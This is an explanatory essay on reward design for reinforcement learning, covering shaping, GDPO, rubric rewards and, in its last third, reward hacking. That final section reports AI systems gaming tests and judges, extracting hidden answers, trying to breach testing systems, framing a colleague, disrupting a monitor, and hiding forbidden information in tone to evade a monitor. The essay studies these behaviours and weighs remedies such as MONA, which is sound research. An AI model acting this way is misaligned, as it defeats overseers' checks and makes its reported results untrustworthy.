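| Reward | Weight on eating, β_F | Weight on neglected actions, β_c | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
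| None, so the agent moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. Its model kept predicting food where it had found food before, but the next worm was always somewhere else, so the agent usually got stuck. The best reward gave the agent about 0.89 for taking an action it had last taken ten steps earlier and only 0.147 for eating. This kept the agent searching the corridors systematically, and it ate over 370 times as many worms as the agent rewarded only for eating.

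Potential-based shaping couldn't have done this, because it leaves the best policy unchanged and its influence fades as the agent learns, while this agent needed a permanent reason to explore. But the bonus made up for a defect in the agent. With a memory of which corridors it had checked and enough time to learn, the agent could have needed only a reward for eating.

Finding such a reward can also take many training runs. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues hid food in boxes and tested 54,000 rewards. When the boxes stayed empty for the first half of each life, the best reward still encouraged the agent to open them, so it had practised by the time food appeared. A designer who can train only one agent would have to guess that practice with empty boxes was worth rewarding.

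### Why animals have many drives

Natural selection resembles this search. Fitness is reproductive success, and there are many generations in which to try out rewards. But reproductive success would be too sparse a reward for an individual animal to learn from. Adam Marblestone, a former neuroscience researcher at DeepMind, points out in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* that the animal would be dead, or have failed to mate, before the signal was of any use.

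Animals find food, warmth, play and exploration rewarding. Singh and colleagues describe experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Learning doesn't easily explain this behaviour, because children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to associate exploring with food.

Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argues that different parts of a brain may need different rewards. Byrnes's example is a young songbird, which has to learn how to sing and decide how much time to spend practising instead of looking for food. If q is the quality of its song, from 0 to 1, the part of the brain that controls singing should get a reward of q. The part that allocates time should get something more like 1 − q for practising, because a bad singer has the most to gain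 from practice. If both parts received the sum of these rewards, every song would earn 1 and the bird would have no reason to sing better.

Good evidence supports the reward for quality. *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong* (Xiao and Roberts, 2026) reports that zebra finches learn their songs without immediate rewards from outside, while the brain chemical dopamine tracks the quality of single syllables. *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is Paying Off* (Duke Today, 2025) describes one team that used machine learning to score thousands of practice songs and compared the scores with dopamine levels.

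However, some of the dopamine signal seems to be a learned prediction. Xiao and Roberts analysed 7,029 renditions of a repeated song phrase by five young birds. As the birds matured, the dopamine peak moved from the end of the phrase towards the beginning. In temporal-difference learning, value spreads backwards from the reward in much the same way, so a bird may need fewer built-in rewards than there are moments when its dopamine rises.

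One reply to Byrnes is that evolution's extra signals are only a shortcut. A bird with a much larger brain and a longer life could notice that its singing improved with practice, predict that a good song would eventually bring a reward, and practise without any special urge. Singh and colleagues quote Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue similarly that a creature that fully understood the world would do best by maximising its expected number of descendants, but that valuing eating and sex for their own sake helps a creature without such understanding.

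This reply is convincing for a learner with unlimited experience, but every real learner's experience is limited. It also doesn't answer Byrnes's argument about perception. If the negative reward from seeing a frightening spider trained the whole brain, a hiker could learn to stop noticing spiders instead of learning to avoid them. The parts of the brain that interpret the world therefore need to learn from something other than reward, such as errors in their predictions.

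Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, proposed that different brain areas optimise different cost functions, and that these change as an animal develops. A duckling, for example, first memorises what its parent looks like, then uses that memory to set targets that help it learn skills such as foraging. Marblestone told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), that AI researchers have neglected such specific objectives because they like mathematically simple ones, such as predicting the next token. Marblestone's cost functions include prediction errors as well as rewards, so this is mainly an argument for many training signals.

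Fruit flies provide some evidence that brains use many specialised reward signals rather than sending one reward everywhere. They have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre in the brain. But Marblestone says the details of Byrnes's theory of how brains produce such signals are far from validated. Engineers also may not need evolution's solution, since a program can play millions of games while an animal has only one life in which to learn.

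### When people want several things

Language-model developers usually add rewards because a right answer isn't all they want. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1 with rewards for correctness, format, keeping to one language, helpfulness and safety. At NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained models with these combinations:

| Task | Rewards |
|---|---|
| Using software tools | 0 or 1 for the required format, and −3 to 3 for choosing the right tool and settings |
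| Mathematics | 0 or 1 for the right answer, and 0 or 1 for using at most 4,000 tokens |
| Programming | The share of tests passed, 0 or 1 for running without errors, and 0 or 1 for passing every test within the length limit |

The usual way to combine rewards is a weighted sum:

$$r = w_1r_1 + w_2r_2 + \dots + w_nr_n$$

The reward for OpenAI Five was also a weighted sum of 21 terms. The weights set how much of one thing the designer would give up for another, but some compromises can't be selected with any weights.

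Suppose a developer could train three versions of an assistant. Version A scores 0.9 for thoroughness and 0.1 for brevity, B scores 0.1 and 0.9, and C scores 0.45 for both. Neither A nor B beats C on both scores, and a developer who wants every response to be reasonably good at both would choose C. But if the scores are added with weight w on thoroughness and 1 − w on brevity, C's total is always 0.45 and the better of A and B always gets at least 0.5, so no choice of w gives C the highest total.

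On a graph of the two scores, A, B and C form a *frontier*, because improving one score means giving up some of the other. The frontier is *non-convex* because C lies below the straight line from A to B. If C scored 0.55 on both, it would lie above the line and have the highest weighted sum for any w between about 0.44 and 0.56. Vamplew and colleagues objected to weighted sums partly because of compromises like C.

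An assistant that behaved like A half the time and like B the other half would average 0.5 on both scores, which is better than C, so the problem is less serious for a developer who cares only about averages. But a user would get a rambling answer one day and a curt one the next. To avoid that, the developer could reward each response by the lower of its two scores, which is still a single number but not a weighted sum. C would then earn 0.45, and A and B would each earn 0.1.

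### How adding rewards hides differences

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If developers first add each attempt's different rewards together, this division can remove useful information.

A system might make two attempts at a problem with two rewards, each 0 or 1. If the first attempt earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which is 0.71 here, so the attempts get weights of −0.71 and +0.71. If the second attempt earns both rewards, the gap between the totals doubles, but so does the standard deviation, so the weights stay the same. Training therefore reinforces an attempt that earns both rewards no more strongly than an attempt that earns one.

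Their alternative, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), normalises each reward separately before adding:

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

In the example, an attempt that earns one reward still gets +0.71, but an attempt that earns both gets +1.41. GDPO then rescales the weights across the whole batch so they don't grow as developers add more rewards.

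Separate normalisation also gives more credit for rare achievements. In this group of four attempts at a mathematics problem, only one is correct, but two are short enough:

| Attempt | Correct | Short | Total | Weight from the total | Weight with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.50 | +0.63 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.50 | +0.37 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.50 | +0.37 |
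| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

GRPO scores the long correct solution and the short wrong ones equally. GDPO scores the correct one higher because correct solutions were rarer than short ones in this group.

GDPO can't preserve every difference. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three attempts each earn one point, two from one reward and the third from the other. They write that GDPO produces non-zero weights, which is true for each reward on its own. But if the two rewards are equally important, the weights cancel exactly when GDPO adds them, and the model learns nothing from the group, as with GRPO.

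*Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into computer programs, points out that a reward that varies a lot can also dominate the total. In the tool-use task, correctness varies by up to six points and format by one. GDPO puts them on the same scale, so a designer who wants correctness to count for more has to give it a larger weight.

### What separate normalisation improved

Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen models to use tools, with five runs for each method. These are the average results on a standard test:

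| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters, before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

A simpler option is to leave out the division, as DeepSeek-V3.2 does. Totals of 0 and 2 then give weights twice as large as totals of 0 and 1. However, the model trained this way in this test never learned the required format.

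Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three models and five sets of math problems. GDPO produced fewer overlong solutions in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, equal in one and lower in four, so the paper's claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO overstates the accuracy results. The largest accuracy gain was on AIME, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO.

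That model had scored 29.8% before training. All three models did worse on AIME after training with either method, in some cases only slightly, but they also wrote far shorter solutions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model exceeded 4,000 tokens in 91.5% of its attempts before training and in 6.5% after GDPO. GDPO therefore reduced the accuracy lost by writing shorter solutions, but it didn't make the models better at AIME problems.

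When trained on programming with three rewards, models using GDPO and GRPO passed about the same share of tests, but those using GDPO wrote programs with fewer errors and less often gave responses that were too long. Other researchers have since adopted GDPO. For example, *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a search agent.

### When one reward is much easier than another

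A model can shorten its answers much more easily than it can improve at mathematics. The 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 updates, while its correctness fell at first. Correctness recovered better with GDPO than with GRPO, but GDPO didn't prevent the drop.

For a 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight on length clearly relaxed the length limit only when the weight dropped from 1 to 0.25. Reducing it to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME solutions by at most 1.3 percentage points.

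Liu and colleagues got better results by giving the length reward only for correct answers. With the original rewards, a short wrong answer earns 1 point, the same as a long correct one. When the length reward depends on correctness, a short wrong answer earns 0, a long correct one 1 and a short correct one 2, so the model no longer gains anything by giving a short answer without solving the problem.

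With GDPO, rewarding brevity only in correct answers raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 53.1% to 57.7%, above its starting score of 55.4%. The share of overlong solutions rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original 85.6%. The condition also made the effects of changing the reward weights more predictable. It suits a designer who considers brevity worthless in a wrong answer, a preference that a weighted sum of the two original rewards can't express.

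### Rubrics: a checklist for each question

Medical advice and other open-ended answers rarely have a single correct version that a program can check. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a list of criteria for each question, called a rubric. A language model writes the rubric, usually from a reference answer, and another judges the responses. If cⱼ is 1 when a response meets criterion j and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

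$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. The rubric's seven criteria include using the right formula, giving the safe dose and explaining why the first dose is smaller.

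In the experiments, essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and warnings about common mistakes 0.9. For this question, the weights add up to 5.3. A response that met every criterion except the safe dose would earn 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. As with short wrong answers in mathematics, a response scored by a weighted sum can make up for a serious failure by doing well on less important criteria. A designer could instead give no reward unless the dose is safe.

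A rubric score contains more information than a single verdict. Seven yes-or-no criteria can produce 128 combinations of results, but adding them with equal weights leaves only eight possible totals.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. On HealthBench, a test made up of 5,000 medical conversations, the best rubric method improved the score by up to 31% relative to training with a judge's overall score from 1 to 10. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the relative gain was up to 7%. A smaller experiment, with 1,000 HealthBench conversations held back for testing, helps to explain the improvement:

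| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone accounted for almost two thirds of the gain from 23.9% to 35.9%. Turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2 points. Rubrics also helped without a reference answer, presumably because a judge makes fewer mistakes when it has specific criteria to check.

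All three rubric results in the table come from a judge that read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. This worked better overall than checking each criterion and adding up the weights, which Gunjal and colleagues call potentially "brittle". In another test, full rubrics led to a score of 37.2%, compared with 34.9% for rubrics with only the essential criteria, so the additional criteria were useful. The labels marking each criterion's importance were not, since removing them raised the score to 38.8%.

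Developers can also combine rubrics with exact checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a study that trained with exact checks on problems with definite answers and with rubrics on open-ended questions. The combination worked better than either alone. The survey also describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning in mathematics, which a check of the final answer would miss.

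The HealthBench gains may partly reflect the choice of judge. GPT-4o-mini scored the responses in both training and the main evaluation, so the model could have learned to write responses that this particular judge scores highly. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is harder to explain this way because its questions have fixed answers, but that gain was also much smaller.

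## Which kind of reward is easier to cheat?

A model is *reward hacking* when it gets a high reward without doing what the designer wanted, for example by learning to please its judge instead of doing the task. People often recommend sparse rewards to protect against this, because rewarding a win means rewarding the goal itself.

### Points along the way

OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people think the goal is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the program scored 20% more than human players on average.

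DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaped reward that changed the best policy, much like the points that sent the simulated bicycle in circles. A reward only for finishing would have given the boat nothing for circling. But the targets were the game's own score, not something OpenAI had added to help the program learn. OpenAI had assumed that a high score meant a good race, so the boat is also an example of using the wrong measure of success.

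OpenAI suggested imitating human players or asking people for feedback. It also considered learning a reward from many similar games, but warned that a neural network might give high rewards in situations that match no sensible goal.

### Fooling a judge of steps

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found this weakness in process reward models when it tested two kinds of judge for mathematics. The Skywork judges estimate the chance of success after each step, and the last estimate is the reward. The Qwen judge looks for mistakes in each step, and the lowest step score is the reward.

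The researchers first edited existing solutions and questions, and measured how much the reward changed on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the average changes for the 7-billion-parameter judges:

| Edit | Qwen judge | Skywork judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Adding a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Changing the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Swapping in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
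| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both judges ignored harmless rewording, as they should. But they took off surprisingly little for a solution to a completely different question.

Next, the researchers searched for strings of 100 tokens that would raise the scores of wrong solutions. On new problems, the strings raised a smaller Skywork judge's average score from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork judge's score rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and the Qwen judge's fell slightly.

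In the last test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on AIME problems with the Qwen judge's score as its only reward. The direct attack had failed against this judge, but within 100 training steps the model was earning the full reward by writing only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Its accuracy fell to 0%, but the judge's score stayed high because that sentence contains no mistake.

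With the smaller Skywork judge, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. To see what the model had learned, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.64 to 0.47. It had been 0.25 before training, so style accounted for 43% of the gain.

Rewording had hardly mattered in the first test, although that test used the larger Skywork judge. The difference between the tests is still plausible, because the solutions in the first test hadn't come from a model trained to raise the judge's score. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) criticises the usual evaluations because they check whether a judge can find errors or rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, but not what happens when a model optimises its solutions against the judge's score.

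The judges were only part of the reason for the low accuracy. AIME problems were far too hard for such a small model, so a reward for correct answers might also have taught it very little, though it wouldn't have encouraged the model to write one empty sentence.

### When the win is itself a measurement

Few tasks have a win as clearly defined as in chess. Developers, for example, usually rely on tests to judge whether a program works. Suppose a developer wants a function that sorts any list, and tests it on ten lists. A program that stores the ten right answers will pass, even though it can't sort an eleventh list. A program can also pass without the answers by making the testing software report a pass.

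Such loopholes matter more on hard tasks. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 passes by cheating. If half of all attempts succeed honestly, cheating earns about 0.2% of the rewards. If only one in 10,000 succeeds honestly, cheating earns ten of every eleven rewards. GRPO would reinforce these cheats strongly, because it gives rare successes extra weight.

Cheating can also make it very hard to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, but more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a huge margin of error. METR considers none of these figures reliable.

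GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had evaluated with this setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. Such attempts would have earned an automatic reward for passing.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. The rate didn't clearly rise or fall with capability, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter. When asked afterwards, the models said less than half the time that their cheating was wrong.

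A setup error made one of these tests impossible to solve. The model tried to get into AISI's testing systems by running code on an outside service, but failed. If developers accidentally included an impossible task in training and rewarded only success, the model could earn reward on that task only by cheating.

METR and AISI tested models after training, so their results don't show whether rewards caused the models to cheat or, if so, which rewards did.

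### Cheating that spreads

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that learning to cheat in training can affect how a model behaves elsewhere. Its researchers gave a pretrained model hints about manipulating rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, learning to cheat could lead to deception and sabotage, and strict instructions not to cheat made both more likely. One possible reason is that a model rewarded for breaking an explicit rule also learns to ignore rules.

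In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at AISI with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. The main reward was for passing programming tests, and they deliberately left three ways to pass without solving the problem.

In one version, the prompt described these loopholes and told the models not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway under most training settings. In another version, the models learned about the loopholes from roughly 70,000 artificial documents before reinforcement learning, and two of the four then learned to cheat. Harder problems made cheating more consistent, which fits the calculation above.

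The researchers then measured how often the models that had learned from documents misbehaved in six other tests. These are the results for the two that learned to cheat, with two training runs each:

| Model and run | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo, 7 billion parameters, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo, 7 billion parameters, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
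| Olmo, 32 billion parameters, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo, 32 billion parameters, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

This only partly confirms Anthropic's finding. Much of the misbehaviour came from the test about framing a colleague. The larger Olmo model clearly misbehaved more than a copy trained the same way with the loopholes closed, but the documents alone had already increased its misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning. For the smaller model, the effect of cheating is less certain, because the copy trained without loopholes had also started to misbehave slightly more.

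Golechha and colleagues also found a problem with penalizing a model for moving too far from the original model, which is a common safeguard. With a strong penalty, a model could still learn to cheat. It misbehaved less in the other tests, but its written reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem, so a developer reading that reasoning would have found the cheating harder to spot.

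These experiments show that cheating an outcome reward can have effects beyond the task, but not that sparse rewards are especially bad in this respect. A model that learned to fool a step judge might develop similar habits.

### Plans that pay off later

An agent can cheat in a single action, such as storing the answers to a test. Over a longer task, it can also cheat through a series of actions that each look acceptable.

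Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns up to 1 point for valid tests and up to 1 point for passing them. Its program would score 0.6 on thorough tests and 1 on very easy ones. Both sets of tests are valid and earn the full point, so the totals are 1.6 and 2. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore favours the easy tests, although nobody would approve of choosing them for that reason.

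Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to stop later rewards from influencing earlier actions. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, trains the agent to choose the action with the highest immediate score:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\,[\,r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)\,]$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person or a model, but has to judge the action without seeing its consequences. In the example, both sets of tests earn 1 point immediately, and the later difference between 0.6 and 1 no longer counts. The agent has no incentive to write easy tests, and has an incentive to write thorough ones if the overseer gives them more approval.

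Farquhar and colleagues tried this with a Gemini model on programming tasks like the one in the example. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write easy tests and earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on separate, more thorough tests. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs.

In a second task, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always indicated the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

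With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model made better decisions than should have been possible without knowing the applicant's nationality, and the monitor almost never caught it. The model had learned to hide the nationality in its tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, the model did about as well as was possible without using nationality.

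The third task was a small grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. The attempt ended when a camera detected a box going in. The agent could block the camera with one box, then push both in and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the rates from the published results. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent cheated in 91.5% of attempts and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of attempts.

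In the two language-model tasks, both methods used the same step rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning led to cheating, because it also counted later rewards towards earlier steps. Scoring each step was therefore not enough to prevent cheating.

Approval can also be cheated when it is based on outcomes. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each rewritten application, and used the result as the approval. The model again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because this helped the copy decide. Process reward models have the same problem when they score a step by how often continuations from it succeed. This scoring can save a lot of human labour, but it makes the reward depend on the outcome again.

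### What MONA gives up

MONA limits an agent to plans that its overseer can recognise as good. In 2016, AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. They deliberately accept this limit, which is the same one Silver and Sutton warn about.

The limit makes little sense in Go, where the final result is an exact measure of success. It makes more sense when nobody can tell whether a strange plan is brilliant or exploits a bad measurement. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most cheating in other ways.

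The quality of the overseer also limits performance. The 99.9% result in the grid task used exact approval. Heath replaced this with a learned judge and saw no cheating in the best run, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so much of the drop may come from too little training.

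MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step. If writing a whole program counts as one step, the agent can still write the expected answers into it. Developers can use smaller steps, but then the agent depends more on the overseer's foresight.

### How exact is the check, and how good is the judge?

A reward for success is very hard to cheat when the final check is exact, such as the rules of a game or a formal proof checker, however long the task or strange the plan. Adding a learned model that judges each step creates a new way to cheat, unless the designer limits how that model can affect the reward, e.g. with potential-based shaping.

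Another option is to make the total partial credit worth less than success, as Clay and colleagues did, so that a model always earns more by solving the problem than by faking every milestone. But this helps only if the model can solve the problem.

If the final check has loopholes, its error rate has to be low compared with how often the model succeeds honestly. Tests that are good enough for easy programming problems may therefore be too weak for hard ones, which the model solves less often. A step judge can help if it makes different mistakes from the final check, because a cheat has to fool both. Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining the two. But training will also search for attempts that fool both, so a developer needs to test the combination by training a model against it.

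Step-by-step approval is harder to exploit than a final score when success is difficult to measure and the agent can influence the measurement. This holds only if the overseer understands each step well enough to judge it in advance, and if later results don't affect the reward for earlier steps. A long research project could easily have no exact test of its conclusions and no overseer who can reliably judge its steps, in which case neither kind of reward would be safe to maximise without other safeguards.
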